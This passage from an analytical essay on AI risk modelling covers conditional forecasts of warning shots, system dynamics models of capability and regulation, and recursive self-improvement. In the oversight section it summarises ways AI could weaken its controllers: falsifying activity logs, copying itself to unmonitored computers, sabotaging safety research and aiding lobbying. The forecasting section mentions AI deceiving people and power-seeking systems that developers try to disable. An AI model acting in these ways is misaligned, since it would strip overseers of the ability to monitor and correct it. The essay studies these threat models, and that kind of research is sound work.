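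Some workshop participants doubted that more complex models are worthwhile with so little data, because a detailed model can look more accurate than it is. This is a good reason not to include every possible reaction, but a weaker reason to leave out the reaction that a policy is meant to change. An analyst who doesn't know how often companies upgrade can try several values and see whether the conclusion changes, whereas leaving upgrades out of the model amounts to assuming they never happen.

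The workshop paper mentions agent-based modelling as another option. An agent-based model simulates many individual actors, such as attackers and companies, responding to each other. Feedback loops are easy to include, but the modeller still has to decide how each actor behaves, which requires much of the same missing information.

### Updating the model instead

An alternative that takes less work is to keep the model static and revise it often. In the white paper, Jackson and colleagues treat regular updating as a core assumption and cite earlier arguments that modellers need to review a model's structure as well as its numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest repeating an assessment after a major change to the AI system, after someone discovers a new way to exploit it, or on a schedule. Workshop participants generally preferred updating in response to new evidence, such as the release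 of a much more capable AI model, over relying on a fixed calendar alone.

Frequent updates work well for describing the present. They are less useful for forecasts, because each new version still assumes that nobody will react to anything after it. The version of the three-state example in which regulation can lapse shows how large the error can be. The table compares the correct chance of catastrophe over the next five periods with the forecast of an analyst who knows the current hazard exactly and assumes that it will stay the same:

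| Situation today | Snapshot forecast | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Regulated | 9.6% | 19.3% |

The snapshot overstates the risk before governments regulate, because it leaves out the chance that they will, and understates it afterwards, because it leaves out the chance that regulation will lapse. When a law passes, its forecast falls by about 31 percentage points, twice as much as it should. More frequent updates wouldn't help, since the analyst already has perfect information about the present.

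Updating also takes people and money, and workshop participants feared that risk modelling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up with new risks. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for them, so that modellers can see which assumptions new information has made doubtful. The same record could include how the expert assumed governments or defenders would react. Readers could then see that assumption, although the model itself would still not include feedback.

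They also recommend comparing several models with different structures, and argue that agreement between the models should increase confidence. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same policy best, that may be enough for a decision. This argument is weaker if all the models leave out the same reaction. Ten models with fixed defences could all rank the same security measure best and be wrong, because attackers would get around it within a month.

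A better reason to have several models is that they can be used to answer different questions. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues want a model that is clear near the risk threshold when the question is whether an AI system has crossed it, and one that accurately represents how interventions reduce risk when the question is which safety measures work best. A static model therefore looks most defensible for judging thresholds.

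### Estimates that trigger a response

But thresholds also create a feedback loop. Jackson and colleagues want the results of a Bayesian network to trigger actions such as closer monitoring or restrictions on deployment. If governments act on the estimate, their actions change the risk being estimated.

Suppose a new AI system has an 8% chance of causing a disaster if developers release it freely, and a 3% chance if the government restricts it. The law requires restrictions when the estimated risk is above 5%. An expert who follows the usual defence of static models would try to include the government's reaction in the estimate. If the expert expects restrictions, the estimate is 3%, so the government doesn't impose any and the actual risk is 8%. If the expert expects no restrictions, the estimate is 8%, so the government imposes them and the actual risk is 3%.

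No single estimate is correct once the government has acted on it. The network where regulation follows warning shots and prevents them has the same kind of contradiction. The expert can avoid it by estimating the risk assuming nobody restricts the system, which means fixing the government's action as an intervention instead of averaging over what it might do. The estimate is then 8%, and the government restricts the system as intended.

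This makes the model harder to test. Analysts normally check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened later. Jackson and colleagues already consider this very difficult for AI because the catastrophes haven't occurred. If the threshold works, about 3% of such systems will cause disasters, even though the model's estimate was 8%. Someone who compared only those two figures would conclude that the model exaggerates the danger, and might raise the threshold.

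## What forecasters expect after a warning shot

An expert who gives a single probability of catastrophe that accounts for society's reaction doesn't have to say what reaction they assumed. Researchers can learn a bit more by asking how the expert's forecast would change if a particular incident happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for human extinction caused by AI.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The paper defines extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. In the later survey, experts gave this a 17% chance on average and superforecasters 0.25%.

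The experts' average forecast went up after a warning shot. This is surprising if incidents lead to regulation and regulation makes AI safer.

### How a conditional tree works

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network of events with deadlines. In each one-hour interview, the expert first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise the expert's extinction forecast a lot. The expert gave a new forecast assuming the event had happened, and the two repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070.

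The tree has no cycles because its arrows only run from earlier deadlines to later ones. An incident by 2030 and another by 2050 are separate variables, much like copies of one variable in different time slices. The events themselves can happen in a different order, since an event with a 2050 deadline could happen in 2027, before one with a 2030 deadline. The tree allows this because McCaslin and colleagues didn't require its arrows to represent causes. A conditional tree shows how someone's beliefs would change as the answers came in, but not necessarily what causes the events, as a causal model would.

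The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions. The researchers used these results to choose most of the questions for a longer survey, in which superforecasters spent about twenty minutes per question. Eleven experts each answered a random selection of the survey questions, so each question got only four to six expert answers.

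To rank the questions, the researchers calculated the value of information, which is how far the answer to a question c should be expected to move a person's forecast of extinction U:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new forecast q is from an old forecast p:

KL(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

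They then divided the result by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. A question scores well if its answer would move the forecast a lot in either direction, so readers can't tell from a high score whether the event is good or bad news.

### What the questions asked

The highest-ranked question for 2030, among both experts and superforecasters, was about "administrative disempowerment". It comes true if AI systems do at least one of the following by 2030:

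- stop at least 1% of a country's population from using all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election in a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months
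- legally restrict more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain housing or employment for at least a year

The expert who suggested this question had included the condition that the "response is insufficient (crappy workaround, security theater, etc.)". The final version leaves this out, so forecasters had to imagine the response. The question also doesn't require the harm to be accidental. A government that deliberately used AI to blacklist its opponents would seem to count, and it probably wouldn't respond by regulating AI.

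Another question does include the response. The answer is yes if, by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without anyone in control of the systems intending it, and the world then responds badly. The response counts as bad if a panel of experts judges, within two years, that it has so far cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%.

One expert suggested the opposite case, a major AI disaster that leads to "very strong coordination" between the United States, China and other countries. The final question leaves out the disaster and is only about whether an international organisation for AI standards will exist by 2050, with a budget of at least $20 million, both countries as members, and leaders who understand existential risk. That question wasn't in the longer survey either, so the survey covered a weak response to a disaster but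 not a strong one.

### The forecasts

This table shows the average chance that respondents gave each event, and the average factor by which it would multiply their forecast of extinction:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 37% chance, × 1.9 | 16% chance, × 13.4 |
| An AI system from a top lab deceives people by 2030 | 66% chance, × 1.1 | 32% chance, × 3.2 |
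| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI system by 2050 | 54% chance, × 1.4 | 38% chance, × 2.4 |
| A million deaths and a weak response by 2050 | Not asked | 6% chance, × 23.2 |

The superforecasters' 13.4 comes almost entirely from one person, who gave disempowerment a 0.5% chance and would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if disempowerment happened. These answers alone score 25% of the maximum value of information, but the same person's answers to this question scored only 1.8% in the quick round two months earlier. On average, the other seven would not change their forecasts. Three of them said disempowerment would make no difference, and one would lower the forecast.

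The figure of 23.2 can't describe any one person's beliefs if those beliefs are consistent. If someone gives an event a 6% chance, learning that it happened can multiply their forecast of extinction by at most about 17, because the chance of the event and extinction both happening can't exceed the chance of extinction.

The experts' figures have a similar problem. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the institute's diagram shows a 31.6% chance of extinction if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 and 14.3% if it doesn't. No expert gave these numbers. Because the experts had answered different questions, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the whole group's average of 17% by 1.9, the average factor from the five experts who answered the question about administrative disempowerment. The result is about 32%, which matches the 31.6% apart from rounding.

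But the two figures don't form a consistent set of beliefs. If disempowerment has a 37% chance, they imply an overall risk of 0.37 × 31.6% + 0.63 × 14.3% = 20.7%, not 17%.

This can happen even if each expert's forecasts are consistent. Suppose two invented experts both put the chance of extinction at 17%. One gives disempowerment a 5% chance and would triple the extinction forecast if it happened, while the other gives it a 69% chance and wouldn't change the forecast. On average, they give disempowerment a 37% chance and would double their forecasts, and the same calculation turns their shared 17% into almost 23%. One of the five real experts did give disempowerment a 5% chance and would triple the forecast. The 31.6% and 14.3% are therefore best read as a sign that these experts would be more worried after disempowerment, rather than as estimates to use in a probability table.

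### Evidence of danger and cause of a response

A warning shot can raise a forecast of AI risk even if it makes the world safer, because it is also evidence about how dangerous AI is. An example with invented numbers separates the two effects.

Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low. The chance of a warning shot is 60% if the danger is high and 20% if it is low. Without any response, the chance of a later catastrophe is 30% if the danger is high and 2% if it is low, so the overall risk is 16%.

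After a warning shot, the probability that the danger is high rises from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If nobody responds, the chance of catastrophe is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 2%, or 23.0%. Without a warning shot, the probability of high danger falls to one third and the chance of catastrophe to 11.3%, although the warning shot causes none of this difference.

Now suppose people respond to a warning shot, and the response cuts the risk by 30%:

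| | Danger high | Danger low | Danger unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning shot | 30% | 2% | 11.3% |
| Warning shot and response | 21% | 1.4% | 16.1% |

The warning shot lowers the risk at either level of danger, as it would if the response cut the risk by any amount, but someone who doesn't know the level should still be more worried after seeing one. For the warning shot to leave that person less worried, the response would have to cut the risk from 23.0% to below 11.3%, a reduction of more than about 51%.

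The result is different if the warning shot doesn't depend on the danger, as when someone sets a variable instead of observing it. If an outside event caused the same alarm and the same response in every world, the odds on the danger would still be fifty-fifty, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 16% to 11.2%.

The 51% cut in risk needed to make a warning shot good news depends on how strongly the warning shot indicates danger. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who asked why the experts' forecasts went up, pointed out that the most dangerous AI systems may be good at avoiding warning shots. If this lowers the probability of a warning shot under high danger from 0.6 to 0.4, a response that cuts risk by about 32% is enough. If the probability falls to 0.2, a warning shot is no evidence of danger, and any response that reduces risk makes it good news.

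### When a warning shot lowers the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they may not have expected administrative disempowerment to prompt a useful response. Another of its studies, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The participants who were worried about AI said that "escalating warning shots", which involved large numbers of deaths or extensive damage, would lower their forecasts, mostly because of the response to them. These participants overlapped substantially with the experts who answered the tree questions.

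The institute's reply didn't include the size of the fall, but the direction suggests that much the same group of people thinks one kind of warning shot is bad news and another is good news. This makes sense if deaths would frighten governments into acting and frozen bank accounts wouldn't. So it would be a mistake to give a model a single "warning shot" variable and base its effects on the disempowerment question.

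The interviews may also have drawn out more signs of increasing risk than of decreasing risk. Interviewers asked for signs of increasing risk by default, and switched mainly when an expert's starting forecast was very high. An expert who thought a disaster would reduce risk by prompting people to act therefore had less reason to mention it. This makes the list of questions poor evidence about whether warning shots in general raise or lower forecasts.

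### Forecasts that can't settle what to do

These surveys measure what forecasters believe and can check whether those beliefs are consistent. An expert who gives extinction a 17% chance and disempowerment a 37% chance can't consistently give extinction more than a 46% chance if disempowerment happens. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often broke this kind of rule at first, and their survey asked people to revise inconsistent answers. They also suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether people change their minds as they said they would.

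The superforecasters' judgments may not be stable over time. For the 2030 questions, their value-of-information scores in the quick round had almost no correlation with their scores in the longer survey (0.03). The extra thinking time may explain some of this, and the researchers also reworded at least one question. Even stable beliefs could be wrong, since there is little evidence that people can forecast accurately decades ahead, whether the forecasts are conditional or not.

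A policymaker can't tell from the experts' forecasts whether to publicise an AI incident that few people have heard about. Publicity could change the response to the incident but not how dangerous AI is, and the forecasts don't show how much of the rise or fall in estimated risk comes from the response.

In the example, someone who expects no response gives a 23.0% chance of catastrophe after a warning shot and 11.3% without one. Suppose a second person thinks a warning shot has a 78% chance of happening if danger is high and a 7% chance if it is low. This person also thinks that high danger means a 50% chance of catastrophe without a response, and that the response would halve the risk. The second person's forecasts are 23.0% and 11.2%, nearly identical to the first person's survey answers, but the first thinks publicity is useless while the second thinks it could halve the risk.

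Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of ten public forecasting questions based on the study, includes a separate question on whether the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. The forecast was 75% in an undated screenshot in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*.

If "insufficient" means the same as in the original study, a cut of less than 10%, then the average cut would be at most 32.5% even if the response were perfect in the other quarter of cases, well short of the 51% in the example. The comparison is rough, because the study's test concerns a repeat of the incident within three years rather than extinction. But someone with these beliefs could reasonably be more worried after such a disaster and still think the response had helped.

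## System dynamics models of harm, public pressure and regulation

System dynamics is a method for modelling the response to an incident, rather than forecasters' beliefs about that response. The modeller specifies how incidents cause public concern, how concern leads to regulation and how regulation slows development, then calculates the result. The airline safety model used this method for its feedback loops.

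### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up over time, like water in a bath, and a flow is a rate that adds to a stock or drains it. Public concern about AI is a stock, because people stay worried for a while after an incident. New incidents add to it, and it drains as people forget.

Modellers often start with a causal loop diagram, in which each arrow has a plus sign if more of the cause means more of the effect, and a minus sign if it means less. Capability raises incidents, incidents raise concern, concern raises regulation, and regulation lowers the growth of capability. One minus sign makes this a balancing loop. The modeller then decides which variables are stocks and writes an equation for each flow, and a computer repeats this step for every stock:

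new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

For example, AI capability might start at 100 on an arbitrary scale and grow by 30% a year without regulation. Each year, incidents add a tenth of the capability level to public concern, and half of the existing concern fades. Regulation follows concern closely, so each point of concern reduces that year's growth by one percentage point.

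| Year | Capability | Public concern | Capability without regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 10 | 130 |
| 2 | 159 | 18 | 169 |
| 3 | 189 | 25 | 220 |

In the second year, capability gains 39 points from its own growth and loses 10 to regulation, while concern gains 13 and loses 5. Every flow depends only on the stocks at the start of the step, which are already known. The loop runs forward through time, as in a dynamic Bayesian network.

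Step length affects the results here too. With monthly steps, unregulated capability reaches 243 after three years instead of 220. But because all the rates are per year, the modeller can shorten the steps without asking experts for new numbers, and can stop once shorter steps no longer change the results.

A delay can often be modeled as another stock. For example, the bills waiting in a parliament are a stock that grows when new bills are proposed and shrinks when the parliament decides on them. If six bills are usually waiting and the parliament decides on two a year, the average wait is three years.

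### Probabilities and evidence

The three-state example of unregulated, regulated and catastrophic worlds also works as a system dynamics model. The stocks are the shares of worlds in each state, and in every period 13.5% of the unregulated share flows to regulation and 10% to catastrophe. The results match those of the dynamic network exactly, because every flow is a fixed fraction of a stock.

Dynamic Bayesian networks and system dynamics models can disagree when the government response depends on which incidents actually occur. Suppose that each year has a 10% chance of an AI incident that does 10 units of harm, and that governments act only if a year's harm exceeds 5 units. A dynamic Bayesian network gives a 65% chance that governments act within ten years. A system dynamics model that replaces the incidents with their average has one unit of harm every year, so governments never act.

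The modeller can fix this by adding random incidents and running the simulation thousands of times. Learning from evidence is harder with a system dynamics model than with a dynamic network. After three quiet years, the modeller can use the network's existing tables to revise the probability that AI is dangerous. An ordinary system dynamics run produces one path from one set of assumptions, so the modeller needs a separate statistical method to work out which assumptions best fit the quiet years. This is one reason to combine system dynamics with a dynamic network, as in the airline safety model.

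### A model for pausing AI

Petillo and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, apply system dynamics to AI capability, public harm and regulation. They built their model during a three-month online research programme, whose announcement, *AI Safety Camp 11*, describes the project as a search for pathways to an international treaty pausing AI development, with insights for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. The announcement adds that the model won't assume such a treaty is the best intervention. Project lead Will Petillo was PauseAI's onboarding team lead when Jacob Hames interviewed him for a podcast in 2025.

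The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market, "Perception" contains present and future harms, and "Response" contains the politics that produce domestic and international regulation. An arrow from Response back to Reality lets regulation limit growth. Petillo and colleagues describe four core feedback loops across these layers:

- More capable AI brings better tools and more investment, which make AI more capable still.
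- Safety researchers use more capable AI to improve their control over it, but they have to keep up with the capability they are trying to control.
- Capability causes present harms and raises future risk. Both increase public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests obstruct it.

Corporate obstruction of AI regulation can reinforce itself. As the economy comes to depend on AI, AI companies have more money to lobby against a pause, and the lobbying allows further growth. Companies can also make voluntary commitments so that binding rules seem unnecessary, or redefine "safety" to cover only low-stakes problems.

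Every variable in the model runs from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and Petillo and colleagues say many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. The model is therefore least reliable near the capability levels that most worry supporters of a pause.

The model represents incidents as a smooth rate. Petillo and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial, because the harms that anger the public are often headline events that occur at unpredictable times. The harm threshold example shows how much this could matter. If politicians respond more to one disaster than to the same harm spread over ten years, a smooth rate will understate their response to the disaster.

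The main finding is that an incident has to go through many steps before it produces a law, and most steps take time and reduce the pressure. People have to hear about the incident, become angry about it and put pressure on politicians, who then have to act. If each step passed on 70% of the pressure, 24% would be left after all four. Some incidents barely get past the first step. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* lists four kinds of harm that make an incident "serious" under the European Union's AI law. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only one of the four, serious harm to property or the environment, plausibly applied.

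Petillo and colleagues conclude that modest transparency laws may be worth more than they seem if they help governments respond faster. They think steps that amplify the pressure matter even more. The public might react more strongly than an incident warrants, perhaps because it suggests worse is coming, or politicians might do more than voters demand. In the four-step example, public anger would have to be almost three times as strong as awareness to make up for the losses at the other three steps.

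They also suggest that the speed and transparency of incident response are among the variables with the most leverage. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it systematically. That would require varying the parameters over reasonable ranges to see which ones change the results (a sensitivity analysis), which they leave for future work because of limited time and tools.

### Whether limits can catch up

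Petillo and colleagues also made a much smaller model of a capacity that feeds its own growth and a limiter that tries to stop it. They describe it in words, but two equations reproduce the behaviour they report. Let C be AI capability and L the strength of the limits on it, measured on the same scale. The gap between them is g = C − L, and both grow in proportion to it:

C′ = a × g and L′ = b × g

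The dash means the rate of change per year. The rate a measures how strongly capability accelerates, and b measures how quickly the gap turns into new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

g′ = (a − b) × g

so the gap grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate a − b. If capability starts at 1, limits start at 0 and a is 0.5, there are three possible patterns:

| b | Capability after ten years | Long-run behaviour |
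|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | Grows by 0.5 every year |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | Levels off at 3 |

In the last case, the gap starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 a year, so its sum over all future years is 1/0.25, or 4. Capability grows at a rate of half the gap, so it gains 2 and ends at 3.

Capability levels off whenever b is greater than a, but the final level can still be dangerous. With these starting values, the final level is 1 + 1/(b/a − 1), so if b is only 10% greater than a, capability levels off at 11. If AI became dangerous at a capability of 2.5, even in the bottom row of the table capability would reach that level after about five and a half years. It would stay below 2.5 only if b were at least 1.67 times a.

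### The effect of a late response

So far, limits respond to the gap immediately. To add a delay, the modeller makes new limits depend on the gap as it was one or two years earlier:

L′(t) = b × g(t − delay)

Nothing restrains capability until the first response arrives. This table uses a = 0.5 and b = 0.75 throughout:

| Year | Capability, no delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
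| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

With a one-year delay, capability has already grown to 1.65 when governments start responding to a gap of 1. They catch up after about four and a half years, with capability at about 3.35. But they are still responding to the gap from a year earlier, so they keep adding limits and capability falls. It eventually settles at 3, as it would have without the delay.

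The fall in capability could represent governments taking dangerous systems out of use, but people don't easily forget how to build them. If capability can't fall, the overshoot is permanent. A model that gave only the final level of 3 would not show the overshoot.

With a two-year delay, capability peaks at about 8.4 and then falls below zero shortly after the tenth year. Capability can't be negative, so the model is no longer valid by then, but the first peak is still cause for serious concern. At these rates, a delay of less than about eight months causes no overshoot, and a delay of more than about 18 months makes each swing larger than the one before.

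Petillo and colleagues write that only the ratio of b to a determines the shape of the graph, while everything else changes its scale. This is true without a delay, but when there is one, speed also matters. If AI development and the response to it both become twice as fast but laws still take a year to arrive, capability follows the same path as in the two-year column in half the time, peaking at 8.4 after about three years. A legislative delay that was tolerable for a slower technology could therefore be far too long for AI, even if governments react in proportion to the faster growth.

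### AI that weakens its regulators

Oversight can also fail in ways other than delay. Sourbut (2026) examines these in the essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which draws on a book of the same name by Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. Leveson sees safety as a property of a whole system, including managers, regulators and courts as well as the technology. On this view, an explosion or a crash never has a single root cause, because several organisations could have prevented it.

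Sourbut describes each of these organisations as a controller, which tries to keep a process within safe limits. A controller needs information about the process, an understanding of what the information means, a way to decide what to do, and the power to do it. An AI company that relies on activity logs can't detect a problem if someone falsifies them, or if the AI system copies itself to a computer that the company doesn't monitor. A regulator may have good information but too few analysts, or lobbyists may influence its decisions. The public may understand the danger but lack the political or economic power to act on it.

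In the capability model, any of these failures would reduce b or lengthen the delay. Leveson prefers companies to take responsibility for safety, partly because official standards can take years to change, but she thinks governments have to step in if companies won't or can't. Sourbut thinks this dilemma is especially bad for AI because the technology moves fast.

AI also differs from most dangerous technologies because it can affect the organisations that are supposed to control it. AI systems could spread propaganda, sabotage safety research or help companies lobby. If they replace human researchers, the companies will have fewer people who might notice a problem and report it. Sourbut therefore expects loss of control to be a process, possibly a vicious cycle, in which each breach makes the next one easier.

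To represent such a cycle in the capability model, suppose b starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.1 for every unit that capability rises, while a stays at 0.5. If b never changed, capability would level off at about 2.7. With b falling, capability never levels off. Its growth slows for about 25 years, to a tenth of its initial pace, and then accelerates. Governments might well think they had succeeded just before they lost control. If b started at 0.85 and fell at the same rate, capability would level off at 3, so a small difference in initial oversight can determine whether capability levels off at all.

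Greater capability could also raise b. Sourbut suggests that AI tools could help societies communicate and coordinate, anticipate new dangers, trace what AI systems have done and protect people from manipulation. The essay doesn't estimate which effect is stronger, which would be hard because the same advance in AI could help both lobbyists and regulators.

### Moderate harms that reinforce each other

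In the models so far, harm matters mainly because it leads to regulation or shows that capability is outgrowing its limits. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that feedback among moderate harms could itself cause a catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. Philosophers such as Toby Ord usually imagine this as one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

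Her main example is set in 2040 and has five groups of problems, none of which would have been an existential threat alone: manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, and unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

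Kasirzadeh gives no equations for this, but a simple stock-and-flow model shows how links between harms can matter more than their individual sizes. Suppose each of the five harms gains one point a year from new incidents, and society repairs half of each harm every year. Each harm then levels off at 2 points. Now let each harm also add a tenth of its own level to each of the other four every year. The level at which repair balances new harm becomes

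1 / (0.5 − 4 × 0.1) = 10

New incidents are no more frequent than before, but every harm is five times as large. If the links were 0.125 instead of 0.1, the harms would grow without limit. An analyst who assessed the five harms separately would judge each one moderate and could miss the danger created by the links between them.

The links also change which policies work best. Without them, increasing annual repair from 50% to 60% lowers each harm from 2 points to about 1.7. With links of 0.1, the same increase halves each harm from 10 points to 5. Preventing a tenth of new incidents lowers each harm only to 9. In a tightly linked society, improving recovery may therefore be more useful than preventing a few more incidents.

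The links also slow recovery. If one shock raises all five harms equally, society repairs half of the increase in about 1.4 years without the links and in about seven years with them. Slower recovery from small shocks might therefore be an early sign of collapse. Kasirzadeh lists finding such signals as an open problem and calls for system dynamics simulations to test and refine her hypothesis.

She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity becoming extinct or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. The hypothesis requires repair to fail everywhere for a very long time, yet the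 2040 scenario describes the breakdown in much more detail than people's attempts to fix it.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that a simpler model would leave out real and important complexity, and that this complexity is a reason to monitor for thresholds and compounding effects. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share their data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. This seems sensible even if the collapse she describes is unlikely, because the data would also help governments deal with the individual harms.

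### Guesses written as numbers

Nobody has measured how strongly surveillance adds to economic instability, or how quickly a gap between capability and limits produces new laws. Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting precise numbers on poorly understood concepts makes guesses look like facts. Some experts at the AI risk modelling workshop shared this worry about complex models in general.

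Petillo and colleagues reply that their experience was the opposite. When they had to define each variable precisely enough to calculate with it, they discovered assumptions they had never examined, and their list of unknowns grew. They regard the diagram of causes as the main product and use the simulation's output mostly to check that the diagram is consistent. If the output is implausible, they look for a mistake in the reasoning that produced it.

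I find this convincing as a defence of building such a model, but it does less for people who only see the finished graph.

Those readers see a smooth curve but not the doubts behind it. The method also limits what the output can prove, because if modellers revise a model until its results look plausible, that plausibility is not independent evidence that the model is right.

Trying different numbers would help, but it would not test the assumptions built into the equations. In the small capability model, for example, limits never wear off. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, capability levels off at 3, but if limits lost 5% of their strength each year, it would eventually grow by about 7% a year. Governments would have to keep replacing the lost limits, but in this model they add limits only while there is a gap, and capability grows whenever there is one. A higher b would slow this growth but not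 stop it.

An analyst could therefore test every value of a and b in the original equations without finding the problem. Petillo and colleagues do ask readers to question which loops and variables the model includes, as well as its numbers. Someone who expects regulation to weaken over time can add that assumption in one line and see the main conclusion change.

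## Simulations of AI speeding up AI research

The small system dynamics model of capability and its limits used a fixed number, chosen by the modeller, for how strongly AI capability feeds its own growth. A static network usually reduces the same loop to a variable such as "fast takeoff", where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. The variable might have a probability of 50% and arrows to warning shots and catastrophe. It has no arrow from regulation, so nothing governments do can change the speed of takeoff in the network.

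Economists and forecasters have built models that calculate this speed instead. The result depends mostly on whether each improvement in AI speeds up or delays the next one.

### When research speeds itself up

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an AI system with the same capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

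A′ = k × R^λ × A^φ

The dash again means the rate of change, and k is a constant. R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, so steady growth requires more and more research effort.

AI adds a loop because better algorithms also increase research effort. Suppose that doubling A multiplies R by 2^s. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate, with the starting values absorbed into k:

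A′/A = k × A^(λs + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, stays exponential if it is zero, and fades if it is negative. When φ is below 1, the condition for acceleration is

r × s > 1, where r = λ / (1 − φ)

The returns parameter r is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

Scarce computing power can decide which side of the threshold a developer is on, because researchers need it for experiments. Take λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, so that r = 1.5, and let research effort depend equally on the number of AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If better AI earns enough money for experiments to grow at the same rate, s is 1 and r × s is 1.5. If experiments can't grow, s is 0.5 and r × s is 0.75. With invented numbers and the same initial growth rate, the two cases look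 like this:

| Time for efficiency to double | Experiments grow with efficiency | Experiments stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.8 months |
| Second doubling | 5.0 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.0 months | 9.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 14.9 months |
| All ten | 31 months | 104 months |

Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after about 38 months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. It omits the time needed to train and deploy each new system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. With a fixed delay, efficiency cannot become infinite in a finite time, but growth can still accelerate.

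The value of s can also fall during the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. If training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, cutting one step's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. The acceleration then stops until AI can help with the other step. Some improvements may also help only in very large training runs, in which case better algorithms would achieve less once developers ran short of chips.

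### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from evidence that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1. They estimate s by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing AI models. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points would have to roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

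The actual increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

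An average over 16 points could hide much of that strengthening. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 30% and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent increase would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold.

The estimate of r matters just as much. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of building a model is included. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

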